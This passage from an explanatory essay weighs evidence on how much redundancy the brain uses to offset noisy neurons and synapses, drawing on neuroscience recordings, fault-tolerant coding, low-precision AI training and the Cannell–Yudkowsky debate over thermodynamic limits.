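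Von Neumann saw that this was a serious problem for machines that compute with quantities. Even with bundles of 20,000 lines, each operation adds an error of about 1%. He wrote that after a moderate number of operations, the values would look more like "a random sampling of numbers than mathematics".

The formula is also optimistic, because neurons share some of their noise. If each pair of neurons has a noise correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average is

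$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{N} + \rho\,\frac{N-1}{N}\right)$$

With 100 neurons and a correlation of 0.1, this comes to $\sigma^2(0.01 + 0.099) = 0.109\,\sigma^2$. The standard deviation is then $0.33\,\sigma$, so the noise falls to about a third of its original level, rather than the tenth it would reach if the neurons were independent. The hundred neurons do about as well as nine independent ones, and even an infinite number with the same correlation would only reduce the noise to $0.32\,\sigma$.

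A correlation of 0.1 is realistic for at least some groups of neurons. In monkeys doing a visual search task, pairs of neurons that responded to the same part of the view had an average correlation of 0.14, according to *How noise correlations impact the amount of information in superior colliculus* (Farbodkia, Shen and colleagues, 2014). That correlation would limit a group of any size to the precision of about seven independent neurons. Shared noise may also help explain why single neurons often detect a faint signal as well as the whole animal does, although an animal that averaged many independent neurons should do much better. *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information* describes this puzzle.

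This limit applies to simple averaging. If shared noise raises the activity of two neurons equally, subtracting one neuron's activity from the other's removes the noise, so it doesn't affect a signal carried by the difference. *Noise correlations in neural ensemble activity limit the accuracy* used recordings from the hippocampus to test the more general rule that noise limits a large population's accuracy only if it changes the neurons' activity in the same pattern as the signal does.

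Where the brain simply averages, shared noise also limits how many neurons are worth averaging. *Variability of Neuronal Responses* cites a proposal by Shadlen and Newsome that the brain averages groups of about 100 neurons. At a correlation of 0.1, expanding such a group to 10,000 would reduce the remaining noise by only about 4%, so a group that large would probably exist for some reason other than reducing noise.

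### Codes borrowed from grid cells

Zlokapa and colleagues wanted to know whether neurons could compute with any desired reliability despite both silent synapses and noisy quantities. Recursive tripling can deal with silent synapses if the network takes the median of three values instead of a majority vote, but only if synapses fail less than 3.7% of the time. Real synapses fail roughly 50% of the time. Recursive tripling also can't deal with noisy quantities efficiently, for the reason above. Zlokapa and colleagues therefore turned to a code that neuroscientists had found in mammals.

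Grid cells are neurons that fire when an animal is at any of many places spaced evenly in a hexagonal pattern across the floor. The spacing differs between groups of cells. Along one direction, each group signals where the animal is within one spacing but not how many spacings it has travelled, much as a clock gives the hour but not the day. Together, the groups can identify a place over a much longer distance than one group can alone.

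A small example with whole numbers shows how this corrects errors. Suppose four groups have spacings of 3, 4, 5 and 7, and are used only for positions 0 to 11. Dividing 8 by each spacing leaves remainders of 2, 0, 3 and 1, so those are the signals for position 8. If the third group mistakenly signals 4 instead of 3, position 8 still matches three of the four groups, while no other position from 0 to 11 can match more than two. The decoder can therefore recover the right answer. This works because the four groups could distinguish 420 positions but have to represent only 12.

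Real neurons produce noisy fractions of a spacing instead of whole remainders. If group $j$ has spacing $\lambda_j$ and signals the fraction $\phi_j$, the decoder chooses the position $x$ with the highest total score over all $M$ groups:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{M} \cos\left[2\pi\left(\frac{x}{\lambda_j} - \phi_j\right)\right]$$

Each group adds 1 to a position's score if the position fits its signal exactly and subtracts 1 if the position is half a spacing off. At the correct position these contributions mostly add up, so the total grows in proportion to the number of groups, $M$. At a wrong position they mostly cancel, leaving a random total of around $\sqrt{M}$. The chance of choosing a wrong position therefore falls exponentially as $M$ grows.

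This avoids the $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$ limit only because the quantity must take one of a fixed set of values. The decoder can then return exactly the right value and remove the noise completely, as a voter does with a yes-or-no signal. An average isn't restricted to such a set, so its noise can't be removed this way.

Zlokapa and colleagues built a "logical neuron" out of many noisy ones. One stage multiplies the coded inputs by the neuron's weights, another decodes the result, and a last stage applies the neuron's response and encodes the answer again. All the neurons in these stages are noisy. The number of groups needed grows with the logarithm of the reliability required, but exponentially with the variance of the noise. To test this, they simulated a network that multiplies pairs of two-bit numbers, with noisy neurons but no synaptic failures. As predicted, the number of neurons grew in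 proportion to $G\log(G/\epsilon)$ at a given noise level. Their general theorem, which also covers synaptic failures, says that a formula of $G$ perfect gates needs at most

$$O\big(G\,\mathrm{polylog}(G/\epsilon)\big)$$

faulty neurons. The $O$ means that the formula leaves out constant factors, which can be large.

They first calculated thresholds for a code with 100,000 groups, but mammals have only around ten, each with thousands of cells. They therefore ran a more realistic simulation with 10 groups and 3,000 copies of each neuron. Averaging the copies removed much of the noise, which left less for the code to correct. The error rate of a NAND gate built this way stayed below the 8.9% threshold with noise of up to about 1.4 (signals in the model run from 0 to 1) and synaptic failure rates of up to about 0.7. The biological values they used, about 0.5 for each, were well within these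 limits.

### Why 30,000 is not the brain's overhead factor

One coded signal takes ten groups of 3,000 copies, or 30,000 neurons. The decoder needs more neurons, and so does the extra layer of correction that would reduce the gate's error from just under 8.9% to nearly zero. If the brain protected every cortical operation this way, the overhead would be a factor of at least 30,000, or 4.5 orders of magnitude. The cortex's 19 billion neurons would then do the work of about 630,000 reliable ones, and Carlsmith's simplest range for the whole brain, $10^{13}$–$10^{15}$ FLOP/s, would shrink to roughly $3 \times 10^{8}$–$3 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP/s.

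But the result shows only that this many neurons are enough. Zlokapa and colleagues point out that a more effective design may exist, and that experiments are needed to tell whether the brain computes this way.

The figure of 3,000 was also a choice. They picked it to match the number of grid cells in mammals, and did not search for the smallest number that works. Since averaging reduces the noise with the square root of the number of copies, tolerating noise of 0.5 rather than 1.4 should take about $(0.5/1.4)^2$, or 13%, as many. That is around 380 copies per group and 3,800 neurons in all. (This rough estimate ignores synaptic failures, which would raise the number.)

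It is also unclear what the 30,000 neurons replace. In the simulation they make up a single NAND gate, one of the simplest devices in computing. A real neuron combines thousands of inputs, which would take many NAND gates even if the gates were perfectly reliable. Building a whole brain from heavily protected NAND gates would be very wasteful, so we can infer little from that design's overhead about a brain that uses neurons more directly.

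Finally, the theorem guarantees more reliability than thinking seems to need. It keeps errors as rare as anyone likes, however long the computation is, and von Neumann's bundles would allow one serious error in 10,000 years. People mishear words and forget names every day, but they often notice and try again, which takes far less computation than preventing every error.

### Exact answers and good-enough answers

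A fault-tolerant machine gives exactly the right answer almost every time. Many systems instead show *graceful degradation*, meaning their answers get slightly worse as their parts become less reliable. If a little noise makes a network recognise 94% of faces instead of 95%, it may not be worth adding thousands of neurons to recover that percentage point.

Modern AI training shows that learned networks can work this way. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes training a language model with 12 billion parameters (the numbers it adjusts as it learns) on 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Most of the training used a format that stores each number in 4 bits, enough for only 16 different values, with shared scaling factors to stretch them over the range needed. The model's prediction error stayed close to that of a model trained with 8-bit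 numbers, with a small gap appearing late in training, and it did about as well on test tasks.

*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compared several 4-bit methods on models of 8 and 30 billion parameters and found that certain layers had to keep higher precision for the model to recover its accuracy. It also found that the kind of error matters. Some of the methods use *stochastic rounding*, which rounds numbers up or down at random so that they are right on average. For example, 0.3 becomes 1 30% of the time and 0 otherwise. Always rounding it to 0 would give a smaller typical error, but the errors would all be in the same direction and add up, as shared noise does in a group of neurons. The study's best recipe kept the rounding unbiased but made the errors smaller than stochastic rounding does.

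These results count against the idea that a brain must protect every operation from error, but they don't show that tolerating errors requires no extra resources. Rounding a number disrupts a computation much less than losing half of all signals. Large networks may also tolerate coarse arithmetic partly because many of their units do similar work, in which case the tolerance depends on some redundancy.

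Only a few layers need higher precision, which suggests that a brain, too, might protect only its most sensitive operations. The overhead factor would then depend mostly on what share of the operations need protection. If 1% of the algorithm's operations needed a hundred times as many neurons and the rest needed no protection, the factor would be $0.99 + 0.01 \times 100$, or about 2. If 10% did, it would be about 11.

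## How much redundancy has been measured in the brain

In theory, the brain's overhead factor could be anything from 1 to tens of thousands, and nobody appears to have measured it directly. Neuroscientists have measured how much more accurately a group of neurons represents something as the group grows. Researchers have also estimated where the brain's energy goes, how much it stores and how fast its behaviour conveys information. Each kind of evidence contains a large ratio that looks like overhead, but most of these ratios have good explanations other than unreliable parts.

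### Pools of a hundred neurons

Shadlen and Newsome proposed in 1998 that the brain averages groups of about 100 similar neurons. This would mean an overhead factor of 100 only if the neurons in a group did nothing else and their noise came from parts that fail. According to *Variability of Neuronal Responses*, Shadlen and Newsome suggested that the noise arises because a neuron balances inputs that raise its voltage against inputs that lower it, which lets it respond over a wide range of signal strengths. When the two nearly cancel, the voltage drifts up and down like a random walk, so the neuron would spike at irregular times even with perfect synapses. If they are right, a machine running the same algorithm on reliable parts would still have to do much of the averaging.

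Experiments on behaviour point to a similar number of neurons. *A Sparse Probabilistic Code Underlies the Limits of Behavioral Discrimination* compared how well mice judge the orientation of a pattern with how well neurons in their primary visual cortex (V1) signal it. The mice did much better than expected from single neurons, but about 75 neurons together would match them, which is less than 0.1% of the roughly one million V1 neurons on each side of the brain. The calculation leaves out noise shared between neurons, so the real number may be higher, although experiments that activated small numbers of neurons with light found a comparable minimum. At face value, this means an overhead factor of 75, again assuming the neurons do nothing else.

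### What the thousandth neuron adds

Microscopes can record thousands of neurons at once by detecting a protein that glows when a neuron is active. Researchers use these recordings to calculate *Fisher information*, a measure of how well an ideal observer of the neurons could tell similar stimuli apart. Four times as much information halves the smallest difference the observer can detect. If each neuron's noise is independent, the information grows in proportion to the number of neurons, but shared noise can slow or stop this growth.

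Rumyantsev, Lecoq and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental bounds on the fidelity of sensory cortical coding*, recorded 1,031 to 2,191 neurons in each of five awake mice as they watched moving stripes tilted 30 degrees to the left or right. The information about the tilt stopped growing beyond about 1,000 neurons. To test whether shared noise was responsible, the team removed it by shuffling the data so that each neuron's response came from a different showing of the same stripes. The information then grew linearly with the number of neurons.

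The average correlation between two neurons' noise was only 0.06, and most of the shared noise did no harm. The strongest pattern of shared noise was about ten times stronger than any other, but it barely affected the difference between the neurons' responses to the two tilts. The plateau came from much weaker patterns that resembled this difference.

Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, worked with fewer neurons and extrapolated. They recorded 273 to 386 at a time in four mice, which watched faint stripes drifting in eight directions, and fitted the information in $N$ neurons with

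$$I_N = \frac{1}{\frac{1}{cN} + \frac{1}{I_\infty}}$$

Here $c$ is the information each neuron adds while the group is small, and $I_\infty$ is the limit that the total information approaches. They predicted that tens of thousands of neurons, out of the hundreds of thousands in V1, hold 95% of the information about direction. By this formula, it takes 19 times as many neurons to hold 95% of the information as to hold half.

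In the newest analysis, *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026) dispute that there is any limit to the information. They used recordings of 17,631 to 21,469 V1 neurons in each of five mice, which saw stripes at angles between 43 and 47 degrees. In one mouse, the information grew roughly as $N^{0.52}$, where $N$ is the number of neurons. The averages across all five mice, corrected for the limited number of trials, imply about $N^{0.7}$. At these rates, doubling the information would take 2.6 to 3.8 times as many neurons, compared with twice as many if their noise were independent.

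Moosavi and colleagues also applied Rumyantsev's method to simulated neurons whose information had no limit, and the method still produced a plateau. They add that a curve like Kafashan's can fit data from a finite set of neurons well even when the information never levels off. Their own conclusion assumes that the same pattern continues in groups larger than anyone has recorded, but their objection to the earlier plateaus doesn't depend on that assumption.

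The 2026 result is somewhat better for premise 1 than the plateaus were. If the information levels off at 1,000 neurons, V1's other neurons can't be there to make its estimate of tilt more accurate, so V1's large size isn't evidence of a large overhead. If the information keeps growing, the extra neurons still reduce the effect of noise, and more of them could be overhead. Moosavi and colleagues also show that a neuron that doesn't respond to the stimulus can add information, because a decoder can use it to subtract noise it shares with other neurons. A neuron that did only this would be a clear case of overhead, provided that the noise came from failing parts.

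### More precise than the mouse

In *High-precision coding in visual cortex*, Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues (2021) recorded up to 50,000 neurons at once in mice. A decoder using activity from V1 could detect a change in orientation of just 0.35 degrees, which the paper describes as almost 100 times finer than the thresholds previously reported for mouse behaviour. Fisher information scales with the square of precision, so V1 holds nearly 10,000 times as much of it as the mouse appears to use.

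A decoder could ignore most of the neurons, noisy as they are, and still judge the angle as well as the mouse. A neuron offsets noise only if the brain would do its job worse without it, so the ignored neurons aren't there to protect that judgement from noise, and the result doesn't imply an overhead factor of 10,000. Stringer and colleagues also found that the visual cortex did not contribute to the variability of the animals' behaviour in a task, so the mistakes must arise somewhere else.

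The size of the gap depends heavily on the measure of behaviour. Kafashan and colleagues collected thresholds for mice that range from 6.6 degrees to between 30 and 40, and V1 is only about 19 times finer than the lowest of these. Rumyantsev and colleagues found hardly any gap when they showed another five mice stripes tilted by 6 degrees to either side. They predicted from the neurons that mice could just tell apart tilts of 2.4 degrees to either side. Studies of how sharply mice see suggested 2.3 degrees, though Rumyantsev and colleagues thought such close agreement was probably luck.

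It's odd that the brain spends so much energy on noise if noise doesn't limit the mouse. Marius Pachitariu of Stringer's team calls this a mystery worth pursuing in *Noisy solo neurons show consistency in groups*, a news article from the Janelia research campus. The right stimulus might make each neuron fire more reliably, he says, but nobody has shown that yet.

### One feature at a time

All of these experiments test how well neurons represent a single feature, such as the tilt of some stripes. One reliable neuron could signal the tilt, so any group of neurons will look redundant, and larger groups will look more so. But the same neurons also help represent everything else the animal sees. To estimate R, we would need to know how many different things a population represents.

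One way to test for redundancy is to count the population's *dimensions*, the patterns of activity that can vary independently of each other. If every signal had 100 copies, this count would level off long before researchers had recorded all the neurons. Moosavi and colleagues cite recordings from the mouse forebrain in which the number of reliable dimensions kept growing, without apparent saturation, up to about a million neurons. This is hard to reconcile with massive copying, but it doesn't give a value for R, because the count can keep growing even when the neurons' signals overlap a good deal.

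Research on the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and decisions, seems to show the opposite. Zheng and Meister note that researchers often reduce the activity of millions of neurons in this area to two or three dimensions. Taken literally, that would allow an overhead factor of hundreds of thousands. But they suspect that the experiments are too simple, since a mouse that keeps choosing between the same two options gives its neurons little to represent. In their analogy, it would be like studying V1 only by showing monkeys a rotating propeller, and concluding that two dimensions capture most of what V1 does.

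A search for outright copies of neurons also found little evidence of them. In the fruit fly, many types of neuron exist in just two copies, one on each side of the brain. In the primate retina, a single neuron of each type covers each point in the view, with very little overlap. So duplicate cells must add an overhead factor close to 1, at least in the retina. Copies may be rarer in the retina than in the cortex, because every extra output neuron in the retina needs its own fibre in the optic nerve.

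Zheng and Meister's other example is weaker evidence. A small stroke in the visual cortex can blind a person in one part of the visual field, and Zheng and Meister take this as a sign that the brain has no spare neurons for that part. But a stroke kills all the neurons in a patch, including any copies that sit side by side.

None of these recordings can detect redundancy among synapses, because they show only when whole neurons are active.

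### Where the energy goes

Energy budgets divide the brain's total energy consumption into parts. David Attwell and Simon Laughlin drew up the best-known one in 2001, for the grey matter of rodents. They attributed 47% of the energy used for signalling to spikes and 34% to the effects of signalling chemicals on receiving neurons. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* cites Levy and Calvert's finding that communication in the human cortex takes 35 times as much energy as computation. It doesn't follow from this ratio that only a thirty-sixth of the energy does useful work and the rest is overhead.

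But a signal has to travel to its destination even if nothing ever fails. For computer chips, *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites about 20 femtojoules (a femtojoule is $10^{-15}$ joules) to add two 32-bit numbers and about 1.3 nanojoules ($1.3 \times 10^{-9}$ joules) to fetch them from memory, or roughly 64,000 times as much. Chips almost never make mistakes, yet their ratio of communication energy to computation energy is far higher than the brain's. This ratio reflects how much energy it takes to move information, so we can't use it to estimate error correction.

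Jamadar and colleagues (2025) compared brain scans of glucose use and blood flow during tasks and at rest, and found that effortful thought adds only 5% to the brain's energy use. But synapses fail at rest too, so any activity that offsets their failures would occur in both conditions, and most of it would cancel out in the comparison.

The brain's energy use is indirect evidence against a large overhead. Quanta Magazine reports that neurons could transmit the most information at about 250 spikes per second, but they transmit the most per unit of energy at below 10, which is much closer to their actual firing rates. Because the brain uses spikes so sparingly, it seems unlikely to send every signal a hundred times.

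### Synapses per bit

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes estimated that the brain's $10^{14}$ synapses store no more than about $10^{11}$ bits, or 10 gigabytes, of learned information. He guessed that at least 10% of the cortex mainly stores things that a language model from 2022 also knew, such as vocabulary and celebrity gossip. The size of such models suggests that this knowledge would compress to about $10^{10}$ bits, so the whole cortex would hold ten times that. As a check, storing 100 bits every second for 25 years gives nearly the same total. On these figures, the brain has about 1,000 synapses for each bit.

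In June 2024, Byrnes raised the limit to about $10^{12}$ bits, after a reader pointed to people with extraordinary memories. Kim Peek had supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word, which might take 3 gigabytes as compressed text. He could also memorise phone books, which are harder to compress. At the new limit, the brain has 100 synapses per bit.

Zheng and Meister found an even larger gap. They assumed that each synapse can store 5 bits in its strength, which gives the brain a capacity of about 50 terabytes. To estimate the most it could ever need to store, they added the whole genome (0.8 gigabytes) to everything a champion card memoriser could take in over 100 years without sleep (less than 4 gigabytes). The brain's capacity is about 10,000 times this total. The calculation leaves out anything the brain might absorb without conscious perception, but Zheng and Meister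 know of no convincing proposal for how that could amount to much.

A commenter whom Byrnes quotes thinks protection against noise explains part of the gap, because neurons misfire and die. But noise protection alone shouldn't take 1,000 synapses per bit. If synapses fail half the time, independently, ten copies of a stored bit all fail about once in 1,000 attempts, and twenty copies about once in a million. Failed transmissions therefore seem to explain a factor of tens at most, though synapses that disappear or slowly change strength might require more copies.

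Byrnes favours two other explanations. One is that the brain processes information where it stores it. A computer can store a bit once and fetch it for every calculation that uses it. Other parts of the brain can't fetch what a synapse stores, so a fact used in 1,000 calculations may need 1,000 synapses. As with shared weights in vision, a machine could save memory by storing the fact once but would still do all 1,000 calculations, so the overhead factor would be 1.

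The other explanation is that spare capacity helps with learning. Byrnes suggests that a small part of the cortex's memory holds what a person believes, while the rest keeps track of a vast number of unlikely hypotheses in case evidence for one of them builds up. Similarly, AI engineers get better results by training a large network and then compressing it than by training a small one. Their chips hardly ever fail, so unreliability can't be why their networks need the extra capacity. A machine might be able to drop this capacity after learning, which would count as an algorithmic gain.

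Compressing the brain's memories also might not save any computation. The AI researcher Jacob Cannell objected that tightly packed memories take more work to use. Byrnes replied by roughly estimating that the language model GPT-3 uses about $3 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP to process and learn from a piece of text, while a tenth of the cortex would use about $3 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP in the 0.3 seconds that a thought might take. This comparison treats one pass through GPT-3 as equivalent to a thought, which is little more than a guess.

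Storage estimates only weakly limit how large the overhead could be. If Peek really stored 3 gigabytes and each synapse can hold 5 bits, the brain has at most about 20,000 times as many synapses as its memories need. This limit is slightly below the 30,000 neurons per signal in the design by Zlokapa and colleagues, but the inputs are far too rough for the difference to be meaningful.

### Ten bits per second

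The largest ratio is between sensory input and behaviour. One eye's light-sensitive cone cells can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, roughly 100 million times the rate of human behaviour, which Zheng and Meister estimate at about 10 bits per second. A fast typist, for example, produces about ten characters per second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information. The best blindfolded Rubik's cube solvers take in 65 bits while studying the cube for about 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits per second, and StarCraft players manage about 10. Zheng and Meister's estimates for reading, speech and recognising objects are higher, at up to 50 bits per second.

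The estimate has held up fairly well for the tasks it covers. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but noted that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate includes only differences that change the outcome of the task. Pressing another key counts, but pressing the same key slightly harder doesn't, even though the brain has to control how hard the finger presses.

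The ratio of 100 million doesn't help estimate R, because a short output can require a lot of computation even on perfect hardware. Zheng and Meister themselves reject the idea that the brain needs so many neurons because each one is noisy. A spike typically carries about 2 bits of information, so one cortical neuron firing a few times per second can transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person does.

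Researchers don't yet know what the billions of neurons involved in thought are doing instead. Meister told Scientific American that the discrepancy would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, and that almost nothing is known about why they can't. Zheng and Meister speculate that because everyday life consists of thousands of tiny tasks (making tea involves 45), the brain may need many neurons to keep switching the right information to the right place. If so, a machine running the same algorithm would also need this switching machinery.

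### The range that remains

These results make some values of R much more plausible than others, though they don't measure it directly. The retina suggests a factor close to 1. Pools of 75 to 100 neurons would give a factor of about 100, but only if each pool carried a single signal and its noise came from failing parts. Neither seems true of the cortex in general. Redundant synapses could raise the factor, but this would partly overlap with the redundancy from pooling, because averaging over a pool already smooths out many synaptic failures.

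This evidence best fits a redundancy factor of 10 or less, which would make the implementation saving at most tenfold. A factor of 100 remains possible. A factor in the thousands would require nearly all of the brain's neurons or synapses to be copies. The recordings that found ever more dimensions are evidence against that, at least for neurons. This is a judgement based on indirect evidence, mostly from the visual cortex of mice passively watching stripes, and the human prefrontal cortex could be different.

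A direct measurement would apply the counterfactual test to a real piece of brain:

1. Record nearly all the neurons in a small piece of mouse cortex while the animal sees thousands of natural scenes and performs many different tasks.
2. Map the connections between these neurons, measure how often the synapses fail, and build a simulation that reproduces the recorded activity.
3. Remove neurons and synapses from the simulation, adjusting the rest to compensate, until it starts to do worse on any of the tasks.
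4. Repeat the removal with every synapse transmitting its average effect each time, so that nothing fails.
5. Divide the number of operations left in step 3 by the number left in step 4.

The result would be R for that piece of cortex. Step 3 matters because the brain may have neurons to spare even with its present failures, and these would otherwise inflate R. Varied tasks matter just as much, because a simulation tested only on judging the tilt of stripes could lose almost all its neurons and still pass. Researchers could then check step 3 in living mice by silencing the same share of neurons with light.

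## Whether the brain is close to physical limits

Some forecasters argue about the brain's efficiency from physics instead of neuroscience. In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky estimated that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than thermodynamics allows. Jacob Cannell replied that the brain comes close to the best that a computer of its kind could do, and inferred that AI has little room for a sudden jump. Both estimates are about energy, so applying either to algorithms requires a further argument.

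### The Landauer limit

To erase a bit is to set a memory cell to a known state, such as 0, whatever it held before. Two possible states of the cell become one. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't let the total number of possible states shrink, so the surroundings have to gain what the cell loses, and they gain it as heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that this heat is at least

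$$E_{\min} = kT\ln 2$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature this is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, or 0.018 electronvolts (eV). The web page *Landauer's Principle* (2016) calls the result "somewhat disputed", but both sides of the argument about the brain accept it. The limit applies only to erasing. As *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures* recounts, Bennett began in 1973 to study *reversible* computing, which saves energy by making more of an algorithm's steps undoable.

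A switch that worked at exactly the Landauer energy would be useless. Typically, an energy barrier keeps a stored bit in place, and random heat sometimes knocks the bit over it. For a barrier of energy $E$, the chance of an error is roughly

$$p = e^{-E/kT}$$

When $E = kT\ln 2$, the error probability is one half, no better than a coin toss, but it falls exponentially as the energy rises. At room temperature $kT$ is about 0.026 eV, so a switch with a barrier of 0.1 eV fails 2% of the time and one with 0.3 eV fails about 9 times in a million.

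Suppose the same 0.3 eV were split among three 0.1 eV switches, with the output decided by majority vote. Even if counting the votes took no energy and never failed, the output would be wrong 0.13% of the time, about 140 times as often as with a single 0.3 eV switch. It therefore makes sense that digital chips use the energy to make each device reliable. Brains achieve reliability at least partly through redundancy, for example with several release sites on one connection.

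Cannell takes about 1 eV, around 50 times the Landauer limit, as the energy of a fast, reliable switch. By the formula above, such a switch would fail less than once in $10^{16}$ operations. In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, DaemonicSigil (2023) objected that a machine can recover some of the energy it uses to hold a bit. Physics requires it to lose only $kT\ln 2$.

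Theory mostly supports this objection. Boyd, Riechers and Crutchfield (2020), in *Refining Landauer's Stack*, did find that reliable erasure takes far more energy than Landauer's minimum, and that the energy needed grows without limit as errors approach zero. But their result covers only devices with time-symmetric control sequences, which are the same run forwards or backwards, and they recommend developing sequences that aren't. Erasing many bits together could also reduce the energy needed per bit. If 100 bits share one safety margin of $50kT$, each needs only about $1.2kT$, though nobody has a practical design for this. Today's chips do lose the whole energy, so Cannell's factor of 50 is reasonable for them, but it is too small to settle a disagreement about a factor of half a million.

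### Half a million times

Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) quotes Yudkowsky's argument at length. Yudkowsky starts with ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's fuel, which may be close to 100% efficient. It is over 1.5 billion years old and all metabolism depends on it, so there was both time and selection pressure to perfect it. Brains are much newer. After a spike, a neuron has to pump thousands of ions back across each stretch of its axon and dendrites (the branches that receive signals) before it can fire again. Yudkowsky concluded that this makes the brain's computation about half a million times less efficient than the limit at its temperature. He also wrote that the brain's software is less than 1% efficient, but ion pumping isn't evidence for that claim.

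The size of the gap depends on what counts as one operation. Cannell's figures of 10 watts and about $10^{14}$ synaptic operations per second give $10^{-13}$ joules, or about 620,000 eV, per operation. If a synaptic operation is worth one erased bit, the brain uses 34 million times the minimum energy, a larger gap than Yudkowsky's figure. If it is worth 10,000 erased bits, the factor drops to 3,400. Sandberg's warning about assumed operation counts applies here too.

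Physicists whom Open Philanthropy interviewed had different views on how efficient the brain is. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near Landauer's limit, and noted that biology sometimes uses chemical gradients of billions of molecules to communicate about 5 bits. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), Wolpert thought that because the brain uses so much energy, it is reasonable to presume that evolution has highly optimised its thermodynamic efficiency. These views are compatible, because evolution may have found nearly the best design that living cells allow, and cells may be a poor material for computers.

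### Cannell's calculation

Cannell set out his physical argument in a 2022 essay on brain efficiency, then restated and defended it in the comments on Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* (2023). He compares the brain only with conventional computers, a class that includes both brains and graphics chips and whose members erase bits at every step. Physics also allows other kinds of machine.

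Cannell's calculation starts with wires. He treats a wire as a chain of tiny devices, each about a nanometre long, that pass a bit along by copying it from their neighbour. Each copy overwrites, and so erases, the device's previous bit. If each device needs about 1 eV to do this reliably, the energy needed to send a bit grows in proportion to the wire's length. Cannell's version of the formula gives about 81 femtojoules to send one bit one millimetre, and he puts the total for the brain's wiring at perhaps a watt.

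A synapse multiplies an incoming signal by its weight. An analog device does this using particles, such as electrons or ions, whose number represents the quantity. When an average of $N$ particles arrive at random, their number varies by about $\sqrt{N}$, so the device can distinguish about $N/\sqrt{N} = \sqrt{N}$ levels. An 8-bit signal has 256 levels and therefore needs about $256^2$, or 65,000, particles. At 0.1 eV each, they take 6,500 eV, close to the 6,000 eV that Cannell estimated for an 8-bit analog multiplication.

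Besides multiplying, a synapse stores its weight, reads it and updates it as the brain learns. Cannell reports that circuits for all this would take 10,000 to 100,000 transistors or more, and he puts the minimum energy for a synaptic operation at around 100,000 eV. The brain has about 620,000 eV available for each operation, about six times as much. On these numbers, the brain is within one order of magnitude of the limit for a conventional computer of its size and power.

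These numbers are rough, though. Elsewhere in the same discussion, Cannell says the brain performs $10^{15}$ synaptic operations per second, which would leave only 62,000 eV for each, less than the supposed minimum. Either the brain performs fewer operations than that or each one takes less work than Cannell assumes.

### Whether wires have a minimum

The wire calculation held up worst in the debate. DaemonicSigil pointed out that moving a bit doesn't erase it, so thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving one. A hard drive drifting through space, for example, carries its data any distance without using energy.

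Cannell answered that on a real chip, a wire that didn't erase would accumulate noise along its length. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), Steven Byrnes, who has a doctorate in physics, disputed that a wire works as a chain of copying devices. Because metal conducts, when one end of a short wire changes voltage, the whole wire changes with it, so neighbouring stretches never hold different bits and nothing gets overwritten. In the prize discussion, Byrnes calculated that a simple cable with a 10-millivolt signal, well above the electrical noise, would need 0.0012 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, about 60,000 times less than Cannell's figure.

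Another participant, spxtr, tested the bound on a commercial coaxial cable. A 100-metre length that receives 1 watt of signal at 5 gigahertz loses 906 milliwatts as heat and, by standard communication theory, could carry about 160 billion bits per second. The cable would therefore lose roughly 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of the 10 femtojoules that spxtr took as Cannell's theoretical minimum.

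Cannell trusted his formula because it roughly matches the energy losses in real chips, but Byrnes attributes that match to chips using the same voltage for wires as for transistors. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, while a wire could carry a clear signal at 0.7 millivolts. Chips use the transistor's voltage for both because it is far easier. Since the energy lost in a wire rises with the square of the voltage, wires lose up to six orders of magnitude more energy than necessary. Laboratories have tried to close the gap with microscopic voltage converters and mechanical switches, but Byrnes isn't counting on either reaching commercial chips.

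Gietelink Oldenziel awarded prizes to Byrnes, DaemonicSigil and another critic, Ege Erdil, for moving the debate forward. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), he wrote that he had been very sympathetic to Cannell's view but was now much more sceptical, and that the model of wires is probably invalid.

This matters more for chips than for brains. Unlike a metal wire, an axon renews its signal along the way by letting ions through its membrane, so it uses energy in proportion to its length. But thermodynamics doesn't require cells to send signals this way, which was Yudkowsky's original complaint.

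### Ten thousand molecules

Yudkowsky joined the prize discussion with a simpler objection. Sending one spike across a synapse takes about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules, which the cells later have to pump back, and thousands of ions flow in and out. Each of these movements is thermodynamically irreversible. He couldn't see how a system that uses so many to send one spike could be within even a factor of 1,000 of the physical limit. Cannell replied that the synapse, like any analog device, needs many particles for precision. Yudkowsky answered that this still didn't explain a 10,000-fold redundancy.

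Measurements of real synapses favour Yudkowsky here. If a sac holds around 2,000 molecules and the only noise came from random variation in their count, the response would vary by about 2%. It varies by more than 20%, a precision that 25 ideal particles could match, so most of the molecules don't add precision. They may instead make the signal fast or strong enough to cross the gap, which cells need for reasons unrelated to computation.

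Cannell's assumption of 8 bits also looks higher than a single spike needs. He defends it for the stored weight, which has to build up gradually from many noisy updates, but accepts that 4 bits or fewer can be enough when a network only uses the weight. By the $\sqrt{N}$ rule, a 4-bit signal needs 256 particles, compared with about 65,000 for 8 bits.

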